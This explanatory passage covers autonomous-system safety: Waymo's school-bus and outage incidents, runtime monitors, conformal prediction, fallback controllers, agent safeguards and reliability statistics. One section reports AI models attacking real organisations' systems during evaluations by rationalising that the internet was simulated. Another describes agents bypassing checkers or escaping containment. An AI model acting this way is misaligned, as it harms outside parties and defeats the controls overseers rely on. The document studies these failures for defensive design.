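Waymo explains in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) that the fault came from an interaction between two parts of its software. One part kept the car from obstructing buses and other priority vehicles. The other predicted the movements of nearby vehicles, and a software release dated 20 August changed how it did so. After the change, the system sometimes calculated that the waiting car was in the bus's way, so the car drove on. The obstruction rule was in the software before the release but had not caused this behaviour. Waymo installed a correction between 5 and 17 November and then recalled 3,067 vehicles.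 It knew of 12 traffic citations connected with the fault, and no collisions.

Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that when Waymo announced the recall, its chief safety officer said its cars had 12 times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers. The cars could still have a high failure rate at school buses, because they spend very little of their time near them. But a large fleet encounters even rare situations often. When NHTSA opened its investigation after one incident, it considered earlier ones highly likely, partly because Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week.

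The correction did not end the violations. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus that was loading students and asked a remote assistant in Michigan whether the bus had active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five human drivers also passed the bus, and nobody crashed. NTSB's preliminary account suggests that the November correction could not have prevented this violation, because the wrong information came from a person. Testing also needed to cover the assistant, the question and whatever the assistant could see.

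In November 2026, NHTSA began a review of 2,895 vehicles to examine whether the correction had worked. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the known incidents happened after Waymo said it had finished installing the new software. Schools in Austin have recorded 19 violations and schools in Atlanta six. In one Austin case, a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing.

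Waymo replies that it has received no school-bus citations since March 2026 (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo*). This is encouraging but weak evidence, because schools were closed for part of that period and a violation leads to a citation only if someone records it and the police act on it.

### Language models that treated the internet as a simulation

Software agents can also leave the environment that their testers intended. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations during tests. The company later found a fourth incident. In each test, a model had to retrieve a secret from a fictional target. The model was told that it had no internet access, but a setup error had left it connected.

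Anthropic first explained the incidents as mistakes about the environment, because the models had repeatedly written that the internet was part of the simulation. In September, it withdrew that explanation in a longer assessment, acknowledging that it had relied too heavily on what the models wrote. It now attributes the incidents to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies continuing, and to recklessness in pursuing a task.

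The change came partly from experiments in which researchers restarted a model from a point in an incident's record, edited the evidence it was given, and checked whether it acted differently. If a false belief about the environment had caused the attack, correcting that belief should have stopped it.

Stronger hints that the environment was real made Claude Mythos 5 more likely to mention possible harm but hardly changed its actions. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The researchers also showed fresh copies of the model individual pieces of evidence from the incident, without the preceding context. These copies were much more likely to interpret the evidence as signs of a real system. Mythos 5 could therefore recognise the evidence but failed to act on it in the middle of the task, much as detection did not lead to a stop in the San Antonio flood.

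The other models failed in different ways. Claude Opus 4.7 correctly identified its target as a real company, but assumed the company was part of the exercise because it had the same name as the fictional one. It attacked much less often after researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. An internal research model spent a long time checking whether the internet was real and concluded that it was in a copy of the entire internet. It eventually realised its mistake and stopped, but that may have been luck, because it kept attacking in most of the reruns.

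An average failure rate would have been little help in judging this danger. Anthropic searched about 481 million records of its models' activity and found no further incidents as serious as these four, which involved seven runs. Dividing seven by 481 million gives a tiny failure rate, but only about 2% of the records showed even possible signs of internet access, and far fewer would have combined that access with instructions to attack something. Anthropic had never tested a model on a cybersecurity exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality.

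Anthropic has since recreated parts of the incidents in a simulation. In one exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated. They might behave safely on the real internet, or they might justify harmful actions there in the same way. It is hard to tell which from a simulation, because a model that recognises the simulation is right about its environment.

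### Machines that keep learning

A machine that keeps learning after release can adapt to a changed environment, but it is then no longer the machine that engineers tested. Suppose the imaginary car trains itself on flooded roads until it fails there once in 1,000 miles instead of once in 100. The same training slightly disturbs what the car had already learned, so its failure rate on dry roads rises from one in 100,000 miles to one in 20,000. Researchers call severe losses of this kind catastrophic forgetting. The table gives the expected failures per million miles.

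| | 0.01% of miles flooded | 5% of miles flooded |
|---|---|---|
| Original car | 11 | 510 |
| Car after further learning | 50 | 98 |

Learning cuts the car's failures by about four-fifths during the flood season. But once the roads dry out, the car fails more than four times as often as it would have with its original software. The company could switch back to that software if it kept a copy and noticed the problem.

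A machine also needs information about which response was right. A car that learned how to respond to school buses by imitating nearby traffic would have learned the wrong response in Austin, where five human drivers passed the bus. Systems that learn from their own results can make a related mistake. A car that crosses shallow water safely 20 times may become more likely to enter deep water.

Waymo updates its cars' software in releases that engineers can test beforehand, which makes the problem easier to manage but does not remove it. Jang treats every release as a sudden change in the risk, so miles driven with the old version are only partial evidence about the new one. The August 2025 release changed how the cars predicted other vehicles' movements, and its effect around school buses became apparent only on the road. Because Waymo knew which version each car was running, it could trace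 the behaviour to that release and replace the software in every car. If each car had been learning separately every night, there might have been thousands of versions to examine, and one car's record would have been weaker evidence about the others.

Companies can limit the damage by restricting what a machine may learn. A car could learn to drive more slowly in heavy rain, while a separately tested fixed rule makes it stop at deep water. Engineers could also require each new version to pass tests involving dry roads, floods and school buses before any car uses it. Both precautions slow adaptation. When a city has just started to flood, the company may have to choose between using a tested car that handles water badly, using an improved one that hasn't been fully tested, and keeping its cars parked.

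## Detecting trouble and falling back to safe behaviour

A company whose cars handle floods badly can also leave the driving software unchanged and add a second system that takes over when something goes wrong. That system has to detect that the conditions or the software's outputs are suspect, decide whether the danger justifies interrupting the trip, switch control to a simpler behaviour, called a fallback, and bring the car to a safe state. The second system helps only if all four steps work. Waymo's car in San Antonio completed the first step by detecting the floodwater, but it drove on.

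### Unfamiliar inputs and gradual drift

A novelty detector compares each new input with a machine's training examples. In one common design, a network turns each image into a list of numbers, and the detector measures how far a new image's list is from the nearest list for a training image. Engineers then run the detector on images of familiar kinds that they kept out of training, and set the alarm threshold at the distance that only 1% of those images exceed.

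Most alarms can be false when the thing to detect is rare, as with the network that sorted faces. If a warehouse cart takes 10,000 pictures, 20 of which show something new, and the detector flags 80% of those 20 and about 1% of the rest, the warehouse gets 16 correct alarms and about 100 false ones.

The detector may also share the network's weaknesses. The braking network that relies on reflective vests might compute almost the same numbers for a visitor in a dark coat as for an empty lane, and a detector that uses those numbers would then raise no alarm. A laser rangefinder would not have this weakness, because it measures distance directly.

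The mix of inputs can change gradually even when no single input is strange. Engineers call this drift, and they can detect it by adding up small deviations. Suppose the cart normally meets two objects a day that its program can't identify. Each day, an engineer adds the day's count to a running total and subtracts three, but never lets the total fall below zero. She investigates when it reaches six. If the counts over five days are 2, 4, 5, 4 and 5, the totals are 0, 1, 3, 4 and 6. She investigates on the fifth day, although none of those days was very unusual by itself. A higher limit would cause fewer false alarms but delay the detection of real drift.

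Factories have long used methods like this to monitor production, and Pan and colleagues include them among the tools that engineers can adapt to AI. They warn that successive data from a running system often depend on each other. For example, if the cart passes one badly lit pallet five times, the day's count could rise by five without any lasting change in the warehouse. A drift alarm is also a reason to check the cart's performance, not proof that it has got worse, because the cart may still brake well for all the objects it can't identify.

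### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns a machine's single estimate into a range with a known chance of containing the true value. For example, engineers could use it to turn the cart's estimate of the distance to the nearest person into a range that contains the true distance at least 80% of the time.

1. They collect nine estimates that the program made outside its training and measure the true distances. In order of size, the errors are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.5 metres.
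2. They choose one of these errors as a margin. With *n* errors and an allowed miss rate of α, they take the *k*th smallest, where *k* is (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. Here *k* is 10 × 0.8 = 8, and the eighth smallest error is 0.9 metres.
3. When the program next estimates a distance of 12 metres, they give the range as 11.1 to 12.9 metres.

The method works because the next error is equally likely to take any of the ten places when we rank it with the other nine. It therefore has an eight-in-ten chance of being no larger than 0.9 metres. If *C* is the range and *Y* is the true value, the general guarantee is

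P(*Y* is in *C*) ≥ 1 − α

The guarantee holds for any program, however opaque or inaccurate, although a bad program will get wide ranges. The cart can use the lower end of the range, 11.1 metres, to decide whether to brake.

The guarantee holds only on average over all the situations in which the cart works. If 90% of the estimates are made in daylight and 10% at night, the range can be right for 85% of the daylight estimates and just 35% of the night ones, and still be right for 80% overall.

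It also requires the old and new data to be exchangeable, meaning that every order of the data is equally likely. A changing environment breaks this assumption. If fog doubles every error, a margin of 0.9 metres is enough only when the error in clear air would have been 0.45 metres or less. Four of the nine measurements had errors that small. Data from a moving machine are rarely exchangeable even in steady weather, because each position depends on the one before.

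### Ranges that adapt

If a machine learns the true value soon after each prediction, it can correct its ranges as it goes. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, replace the fixed miss rate α with a working rate α_t and update it after every prediction:

α_(t+1) = α_t + γ(α − err_t)

Here err_t is 1 if the last range missed the true value and 0 if it didn't, and γ controls the size of the adjustment. The experiments used an α of 0.1 and a γ of 0.005. A miss therefore lowers the working rate from 0.1 to 0.0955, which makes the next range wider. A success raises the rate by 0.0005, so nine successes cancel one miss.

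The researchers tested the method by predicting how much share prices would vary from day to day. During the 2008 financial crisis, ranges with a fixed miss rate failed badly for the American mortgage company Fannie Mae. The adaptive ranges contained the actual value close to the intended 90% of the time, measured over periods of about two years.

This long-run success doesn't depend on exchangeable data or on any other assumption about how the environment changes. Gibbs and Candès prove that after *T* predictions, the actual miss rate differs from α by at most

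(max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ) / (*T*γ)

where α₁ is the starting rate. With their settings, this comes to 181/*T*. After 1,000 predictions, the miss rate could still be as high as 28%, but after 100,000 it has to be within 0.2 percentage points of 10%.

*Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes this as a weaker guarantee than the original one, because it covers only the average over a stream of data, not the next prediction. Starting from a working rate of 0.1, the method can miss 23 times in a row before the rate falls below zero and the range becomes infinitely wide. A car making ten predictions a second at 15 metres per second would travel about 35 metres in that time. The infinite range is certain to be right, but it gives no information about where the obstacle is, so the car should probably stop. The method also aims for misses on 10% of predictions, not fewer,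 so a long run of successes narrows the ranges until misses return.

*Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai, 2026) uses the same update to decide when a robot should switch to a safer controller. A network scores how safe each proposed action is. When the scores prove too optimistic, the system requires a higher score before allowing the next action. The researchers tested it on a simulated car that had to reach a series of goals without hitting obstacles. The table gives averages over runs of 1,000 steps.

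| Control | Steps the network scored as unsafe | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|
| Main controller alone | 287 | 5.9 |
| Switch at a fixed score | 140 | 1.2 |
| Adaptive switch, strictest setting | 20 | 0.8 |

The adaptive switch greatly reduced unsafe steps, but the car reached about a seventh as many goals as it did with no switch. Most of that loss came from using a switch at all, since the car lost almost as many goals with the fixed score. Steps were counted as unsafe based on the network's output, not on collisions, so an error in the network could affect both the control and the measurement. Huriot and colleagues call their guarantee "soft" because it limits how often errors happen but does not rule out any particular error.

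### False alarms and missed dangers

In May 2016, a student pilot passed out while turning an F-16 fighter jet over Arizona. The jet dived from more than 17,000 feet to less than 8,000 in under ten seconds. A system called Auto GCAS then predicted a crash, rolled the wings level and pulled up, and the jet recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a collision-avoidance system for aircraft whose designers ranked preventing collisions third, after doing no harm and not interfering with the pilot. One pilot said that a single unnecessary climb would probably lead pilots to turn the system off and so lose its protection. To find the right moment to intervene, researchers had pilots fly towards the ground and pull up when they no longer felt comfortable. The designers concluded that pilots would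 not consider the system a nuisance if it waited until less than 1.5 seconds remained.

Lift doors need the opposite balance. A door that reopens unnecessarily wastes a few seconds, and passengers can take the stairs, but one that fails to detect a person may injure them. Hobbs and colleagues therefore recommend studying the acceptable rates of false alarms and missed dangers separately for each system.

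Even afterwards, it can be hard to tell whether an intervention was necessary. If a driverless car brakes and nothing happens, the braking may have prevented a crash, or there may have been no danger. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) explain that engineers have to reconstruct what would have happened without the intervention, including how other drivers might have reacted. In one entry in their invented log, a car 22.4 metres from an object brakes unnecessarily. Two entries later, at almost the same speed and 20.9 metres away, it fails to brake when it should. If the log recorded both entries only as "failures", engineers could not tell from it whether to make the monitor more or less sensitive.

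### Switching to a simpler controller

Engineers can sometimes use a program they can't verify if they pair it with a simpler one they can. Lui Sha calls this "using simplicity to control complexity". *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) gives the example of a fast but unverified program for sorting a list. A small verified program lets the fast one rearrange the items but not add, change or delete any. It then checks that the result is in order, which is much easier than sorting. If the result is wrong or late, a slow, verified program sorts the list instead, so the output is always correct, even if the fast program is full of errors.

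A steering command is harder to check than a sorted list, because there may be no way to tell whether it is the best one. Sha's Simplex design therefore tests only whether the machine could still recover after carrying it out. The design has three parts:

- a high-performance controller that nobody has fully verified, such as a neural network
- a simple, verified controller that can keep the machine safe
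- a monitor that switches to the simple controller before recovery becomes impossible

*Certified Control* (2021) describes two regions that the designer has to identify. The safe region contains the states in which nothing bad has happened. The recovery region is a smaller region within it, from which the simple controller can always keep the machine safe. Hobbs and colleagues point out that a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour hasn't crashed yet, but no controller can save it. The monitor has to switch to the simple controller while the car is still in the recovery region.

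The Boeing 777 airliner uses a similar arrangement. Its normal flight software is complex and works well in a wide range of conditions. The backup uses the simpler control rules of the older Boeing 747, which had been in service for more than 25 years when Sha wrote. The normal software is supposed to keep the aircraft within the limits that the backup can handle.

In driverless cars, engineers often call the three parts the doer, the checker and the fallback. The doer proposes a path, and the checker approves it, rejects it or switches to the fallback, which might pull the car over. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) explains that the aim is to limit the learned controller's authority to conditions in which the safety assumptions hold, rather than to verify the controller itself. This helps when software updates invalidate earlier test evidence,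 because a company that changes the doer doesn't need to verify the checker and fallback again, provided their assumptions still hold.

A second copy of the doer would make a poor checker, because it would make the same mistakes. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) recommends using different algorithms or different kinds of sensor, which are less likely to fail together. The checker also has to keep working when the doer breaks down. In *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), Nesti, Salamini and colleagues divided the computer on a small wheeled rover into two isolated parts. A neural network ran in one part, which had internet access. The monitor and the simple controller ran in the other, which had no internet access and had sole control of the motors.

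### When to start braking

The monitor for a car can compare the distance to an obstacle with the distance the car needs to stop. If the car travels at speed *v*, takes time *t* to react and then slows at a constant rate *a*, the stopping distance is

*d* = *vt* + *v*²/(2*a*)

The table shows the result for a car travelling at 15 metres per second (about 34 miles per hour) with a delay of half a second.

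| Road | Braking rate | Distance during the delay | Distance while braking | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 6 m/s² | 7.5 m | 18.75 m | about 26 m |
| Wet | 3 m/s² | 7.5 m | 37.5 m | 45 m |

A monitor designed for dry roads switches to the brakes when an obstacle is 26 metres away. On a wet road, that is 19 metres too late, and the car hits the obstacle at about 10.6 metres per second, or 24 miles per hour. The monitor, the switch and the brakes all work as designed, but the assumed braking rate is wrong.

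The company could set the monitor for wet roads all the time. On dry roads, the car would then brake 19 metres earlier than necessary, often for people who were about to step out of the way. The company could instead add a sensor that detects wet roads, but then the car's safety would depend on that sensor. Or the car could drive more slowly in the rain, since at about 11 metres per second it can stop within 26 metres even on the wet road.

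Nesti and colleagues faced this problem because their rover slid on a smooth corridor floor. They found by experiment how far from an obstacle it had to start slowing down. They then limited it to 1.5 metres per second at one distance and 1 metre per second closer in, and made it stop completely closer still. When someone threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the monitor triggered a stop within a tenth of a second. A person then had to acknowledge the stop before the neural network could drive again. This requirement prevents the rover from switching rapidly between its controllers, but it would be inconvenient for a car with no driver.

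### Filters that correct each action

Simplex replaces the main controller completely, so passengers may feel a sudden, hard stop. A shield is a more flexible filter that checks each proposed action and blocks those that could make a safe recovery impossible. It can allow any action that passes the check, so it doesn't have to use a single fallback. Researchers also use shields while training a machine by trial and error, so that it can learn without crashing.

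A control barrier function gives engineers a precise way to write such a filter. It is a function *h* of the machine's state *x* that is zero or more when the state is safe and negative when it isn't. If *x*′ is the state that would follow a proposed action after a short time Δ*t*, the filter allows the action only when

*h*(*x*′) ≥ (1 − γΔ*t*) *h*(*x*)

The constant γ, unrelated to the γ in conformal prediction, sets how quickly the machine may use up its safety margin. For the braking car, *h* could be the distance to the obstacle minus the stopping distance. If γ is 3 and the filter checks every tenth of a second, the car must keep at least 70% of its margin at each step. At a steady 15 metres per second, the margin shrinks by 1.5 metres per step, which is more than 30% once the margin falls below 5 metres. On a dry road, the filter therefore starts to slow the car gently about 31 metres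 from the obstacle, instead of braking hard at 26.

In *Context-Conditioned Hamilton–Jacobi Reachability for Adaptive Safety Filtering*, Sahin, Yazoglu and colleagues (2026) tested a barrier filter on a full-size electric car close to the limit of its tyres' grip. At each step, the filter chose from 129 possible commands the one closest to the driver's that met its safety condition. When a professional driver tried to leave the marked course, the filter changed his commands 84% of the time while the car was moving, and near the edge it often steered the opposite way. In every session, it kept the car's centre of gravity inside the lines, though not necessarily the whole car.

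The filter's safety depended on using the right value for the road's grip. In simulations with a true grip of 0.72, the car left the course in 73% of trials when the filter used a value of 0.92. This error resembles that of the monitor that used a dry braking rate on a wet road. But the car also left the course in 17% of trials when the filter used 0.52, which should have been cautious. Braking early is usually safe, but steering as if the road were slippery can take a car off a road with good grip.

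When the filter was given the correct grip value, the simulated car never left the course, at any grip from 0.4 to 2.0. One filter can therefore work in many conditions if another part of the system recognises them accurately. Sahin and colleagues drove the real car only on dry pavement and only with small errors in the assumed grip. They don't treat their barrier function as a proof of safety, because it was a trained network.

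A filter that only avoids danger can keep a machine from doing its job well. *Winning a Won Game* (2026) reports on 1,000 simulated car races with each of several filters. Cars with a filter designed only to avoid danger were safe in 98.2% of races but tended to stay stuck behind slower cars, overtaking about once per race. A filter that also aimed at getting ahead and staying there was safe in 98.0% of races and allowed almost ten overtakes per race. A third filter, which aimed at getting ahead but not at staying there, was safe in only 57% of races. Safety and progress can therefore conflict less than the results of Huriot and colleagues suggest, at least in a simulated race.

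### When stopping is not safe

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco and turned off many traffic lights. Some of Waymo's driverless taxis stopped in the middle of junctions, and other drivers had to swerve around them, as Fortune (2025) reports.

According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars' software treats a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but a car sometimes asks for confirmation before it crosses. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day. However, they sent so many requests at once that a backlog formed, and cars waiting for answers added to the congestion. Waymo then suspended the service, had its cars pull over and park, and brought them back to its depots in groups.

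Waiting for help is unsafe when many cars do it at once, even though it may be safe for one car at one dark junction. Suppose a company's staff can answer 20 requests a minute and normally get five. If a power cut raises the number of requests to 60 a minute, the backlog grows by 40 a minute. After ten minutes, 400 cars are waiting, and the last of them will wait 20 minutes for an answer. Neither tests of individual cars nor a small outage would reveal this problem. Waymo says it introduced the confirmations early in its deployment and that they worked during smaller outages.

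Waymo responded by giving its cars more information about power cuts so that they can cross dark junctions more decisively. This should shorten the queue, but it also means that people check fewer decisions. The effect on safety depends on how often those checks prevented mistakes, and that figure isn't in Waymo's account. Human confirmation can also be wrong, as when the remote assistant gave the wrong answer about the school bus in Austin.

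Some machines can't stop. An aeroplane has to keep moving to stay in the air, so its fallback may be to fly in circles at a safe height. Hobbs and colleagues describe a similar fallback for spacecraft, which can enter an orbit that keeps them clear of other objects. Circling uses fuel, so the aeroplane also needs a plan for landing. A robotaxi likewise needs to reach a place where it can wait without blocking traffic or a fire engine, and the monitor has to switch to the fallback early enough for it to get there.

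### Safeguards for AI agents

The same design can limit what an AI agent does. Pan and colleagues suggest specifying an agent's work as carefully as a junior operator's, while restricting its authority like that of an untrusted computer account. The table shows how the parts might correspond for an agent that processes a warehouse's refunds.

| Part | Driverless car | Refund agent |
|---|---|---|
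| Doer | Network that proposes a path | Language model that proposes a refund |
| Checker | Program that compares the distance to an obstacle with the stopping distance | Program that checks the amount against the order |
| Fallback | Brake or pull over | Hold the refund and ask an employee |
| Safe state | Parked out of traffic | No money sent and the order unchanged |

Permissions are the simplest safeguard. Engineers follow the principle of least privilege, giving a program only the access that its task requires. If the agent can refund at most 20 customers an hour, up to $50 each, it can't send out more than $1,000 an hour, however badly the language model behaves. The warehouse can be sure of that limit without knowing how reliable the model is, just as Sha didn't need to trust his fast sorting program. But the agent could still send $1,000 an hour to the wrong people.

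Actions that nobody can undo have to be checked before the agent takes them. A separate program could stop the agent from deleting records or making a large payment until an employee approves. Pan and colleagues argue that written instructions are not enough, and that companies should turn them into permissions and checks that the agent cannot waive. An instruction in the prompt not to delete anything relies on the same model it is meant to restrain, so it gives no protection if the model ignores it.

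Rollback, or restoring an earlier state, is useful for actions that people can undo. An AI agent might change customers' addresses in a copy of the database, and the company would replace the original only after checking the copy. The company can't recall a sent email, but it could hold outgoing emails for ten minutes so that an employee or a monitor can cancel them.

The agent also needs a way to pass difficult cases to a person. If it handles 1,000 refunds a day and refers 5% of them to staff, at four minutes each, the staff need a little over three hours a day to review them. If it refers every refund, the staff need almost 67 hours. They would probably start to approve refunds without reading them, or leave customers waiting, as happened to the robotaxis in San Francisco. A fault that affects many refunds at once could overwhelm the staff even if the agent usually refers few cases.

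### Where the comparison with cars weakens

A monitor can estimate a car's stopping distance from a few measurements and a law of physics, but it has no comparable formula for predicting whether an email will mislead a customer or a code change will cause a fault next month. Some software tasks are easy to check, such as sorting a list or keeping a payment below a limit. For others, the company may have to use a second language model to check the first, even though neither has been verified.

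The two models may also make the same mistakes. Suppose an agent proposes a harmful action in 1% of its tasks. If a checker misses 1% of harmful actions, and its misses are unrelated to the agent's mistakes, a harmful action would get through in one in 10,000 tasks. If the checker fails in nearly all the cases where the agent does, that could rise to almost one in 100. Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which agents built on the same model often failed together, so engineers can't simply multiply the failure rates to estimate how often both will fail.

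An agent may also find a way around the checker. The rover's neural network could produce a bad steering command, but it could reach the motors only through the checker. An agent that can write programs and use the internet might reach the payment system through another tool, or use a password that someone left in a file. Pan and colleagues point to cybersecurity tests in which agents got past the barriers meant to contain them. A check on refunds therefore works only if the agent has no other way to send money.

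Stopping a software agent partway through a task can be as dangerous as stopping a car in a junction. If a monitor stops an agent that has moved 6,000 of 10,000 customer records to a new system, some orders may now go to the old system and some to the new one, and restoring yesterday's backup would erase today's orders. The company can avoid this by keeping the old system in use while the agent copies all the records, then switching over in one step after a check. The agent can then stop safely at any time before the switch, but someone has to plan the work in that order before it starts.

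## How much evidence a claim of reliability needs

Even a car with a good fallback will sometimes fail, so its maker has to show that it fails rarely enough. The simplest evidence is a long record without failures, and a claim of rarer failures needs a longer record.

### The rule of three

If a brake fails with probability *q* at each use, independently of the others, its chance of *n* clean uses is (1 − *q*)ⁿ. A manager who has tested the brake *n* times without a failure wants to know how high *q* could still be. She can rule out any value that would have given her clean record less than a 5% chance. The highest value that remains satisfies

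(1 − *q*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *q*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *q*, ln(1 − *q*) is close to −*q*, so *q* is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 3,000 tests without a failure, the manager can say with 95% confidence that the brake fails at most once in 1,000 uses. To claim at most one failure in 10,000 uses, she needs 30,000 such tests.

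Each failure during the tests raises the bound, to about 4.7/*n* with one failure, 6.3/*n* with two and 7.8/*n* with three. A manager who sees one failure therefore needs about 47,000 tests in all, instead of 30,000, to support the same claim.

A good machine can easily fail such a test. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock applied the rule to driverless cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). Americans drive about 92 million miles for each road death, so a car would have to cover about 275 million miles without a death to show that it is at least as safe. A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. But a car as safe as human drivers would average about three deaths over that distance and have only a 5% chance of having none. A car with half the human death rate would have a 22% chance, and one with a tenth of the human rate would have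 a 74% chance.

For aviation's target of one catastrophic failure per billion hours, the rule requires three billion hours of testing without a failure. That would take one machine about 340,000 years, or a thousand machines running together about 340 years. In 1993, Ricky Butler and George Finelli, and separately Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini, concluded that nobody can demonstrate such reliability for software by testing it before use. Butler and Finelli added that combining several programs doesn't solve the problem, because confirming that the programs fail independently would take just as much testing.

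### What driverless fleets have recorded

The distance that Kalra and Paddock calculated, 275 million miles, no longer looks impossible to cover. Koopman made a similar calculation in *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress*, when Waymo was providing 50,000 paid rides a week. At five miles a ride, the fleet would have needed more than 20 years to cover the 300 million miles he thought necessary. Waymo (2026) reported more than 220 million driverless miles by the end of March 2026, and the total had reached 271.3 million by the end of June. At that pace, the fleet would cover another 275 million miles in about 16 months.

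Waymo compares its crashes with those that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. It counts crashes regardless of fault. The table gives approximate totals, calculated from Waymo's figures.

| Type of crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% fewer |
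| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% fewer |

Chance does not plausibly explain these differences. Even for serious crashes, where Waymo's count is lowest, the upper bound for three events is 7.8, which is 87% below 58.

The choice of comparison is easier to dispute. Many crashes by human drivers are never reported to the police, so Waymo raises the human figure for injury crashes, using a national estimate that may not fit each city. Koopman points out that new cars like Waymo's are much safer than the average car on the road, which is about 12 years old. The insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, addressed this by comparing Waymo's insurance claims over about 25 million miles with those of human drivers of recent models. Waymo had 90% fewer injury claims, almost the same as the 92% reduction against all drivers.

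*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a comparison from outside the company, examined crashes from 2021 to 2024 for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American insurers fund. It counted only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police, and found 64 in about 50 million driverless Waymo miles. According to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), this was 68% fewer per mile than human drivers had, and there were 81% fewer injury crashes. Waymo's overall crash rate was 76% lower than human drivers' in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco, and 4% higher in Austin, where it had driven relatively little.

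These studies give strong evidence that Waymo's cars have had fewer injury crashes than human drivers on city streets. They leave several other questions open:

- Deaths. Waymo says it hasn't driven far enough for a statistically significant comparison, and does not report deaths separately from serious injuries. The figure of 275 million miles assumes no deaths at all. With one, the requirement would be about 436 million. It would also be higher if people in new cars on the same streets have fewer deaths than the national average.
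- Individual cities. Waymo reports 100% fewer serious crashes in Atlanta, where it had none in 8.6 million miles. Human drivers would have had about 1.9, and would have had a 15% chance of having none.
- Unusual types of crash. Waymo's cars had nine head-on collisions in which an airbag deployed, against 13 expected, which could easily be luck.
- Other conditions. The comparison leaves out freeways, and Waymo's cities get hardly any snow.
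- Other companies. IIHS could calculate a rate only for Waymo, because companies must report crashes but not miles.

The result can also depend on which human drivers are used for comparison. Miller (2026) quotes a claim by the organisation Impact NYC that Waymo has a higher rate of serious crashes than New York's taxis and other for-hire cars, and rejects it. By Waymo's count, its cars have one serious crash in about 90 million miles. To have a lower rate, New York's for-hire drivers would have to seriously injure people less often than average American drivers kill them, so Impact NYC and Waymo are probably counting different things. Waymo says that no public data exist for comparing its crashes with those of taxis across a wide range of outcomes.

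### Evidence before the fleet is on the road

A company must decide whether to put a new kind of car on the road before it has fleet records for that car. Popov, Strigini and colleagues (2025) note in *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections* that a company can do only a limited amount of trial driving before mass deployment, so it needs some other basis for confidence. They propose dividing an accident into steps whose probabilities engineers can measure separately. First a hazard appears, then the car's sensors miss it or detect it late, and finally the situation either resolves itself or ends in a crash.

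For example, suppose a car meets 20 hazards an hour that require braking, overlooks one in 100,000, and crashes one in every 20 times it overlooks one. It then crashes once every 100,000 hours, which is about the German average that Popov and colleagues cite. Showing this directly would take 300,000 hours without a crash. Showing that the car overlooks at most one hazard in 100,000 would take 300,000 hazards with none overlooked, or 15,000 hours.

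The saving depends on the model being right. Popov and colleagues include only hazards that require braking, so their calculation leaves out a car driving into a flood. They also take hazard frequencies from records of human driving, and a driverless car may end up in different situations.

Making dangerous events more common in a simulation allows a crash rate to be estimated from far fewer simulated miles. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does this with importance sampling. If simulated drivers cut in front of the car 1,000 times as often as real drivers do, each crash that follows counts as a thousandth of a crash, which keeps the estimated rate correct on average. But the estimate is correct only for the simulated world, and the real rate will be higher if real drivers cut in more sharply than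 simulated ones.

In *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025) reviewed many proposals for reducing road testing. All had substantial shortcomings, and none could fully replace driving on real roads.

### Starting from partial beliefs

Before testing a machine, engineers usually know something about how its developers worked and how similar machines have performed. The rule of three does not use this knowledge. It also does not give the probability that the machine is reliable, because it measures only how unlikely a record without failures would be if the machine were unreliable.

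Bayesian statistics starts from a prior, a set of probabilities describing what someone believes before seeing the data, and updates it as the data arrive. A full prior assigns a probability to every possible failure rate, but hardly anyone has beliefs that detailed. In conservative Bayesian inference, people state only the beliefs they can defend. The method then finds the prior least favourable to the claim of reliability among those that fit these beliefs.

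Suppose an engineer is 90% confident that a brake meets its target of one failure in 10,000 uses, and has no other firm beliefs about it. She wants to be 95% confident that it fails at most once in 1,000 uses. The least favourable prior puts her 90% exactly at the target, because a brake that only just meets it is the good brake least likely to pass a long test. It puts the other 10% just above one failure in 1,000, because that is the bad brake most likely to pass. If *a* is her initial confidence, then after *n* clean uses her confidence in the claim is at least

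*a* × 0.9999ⁿ / (*a* × 0.9999ⁿ + (1 − *a*) × 0.999ⁿ)

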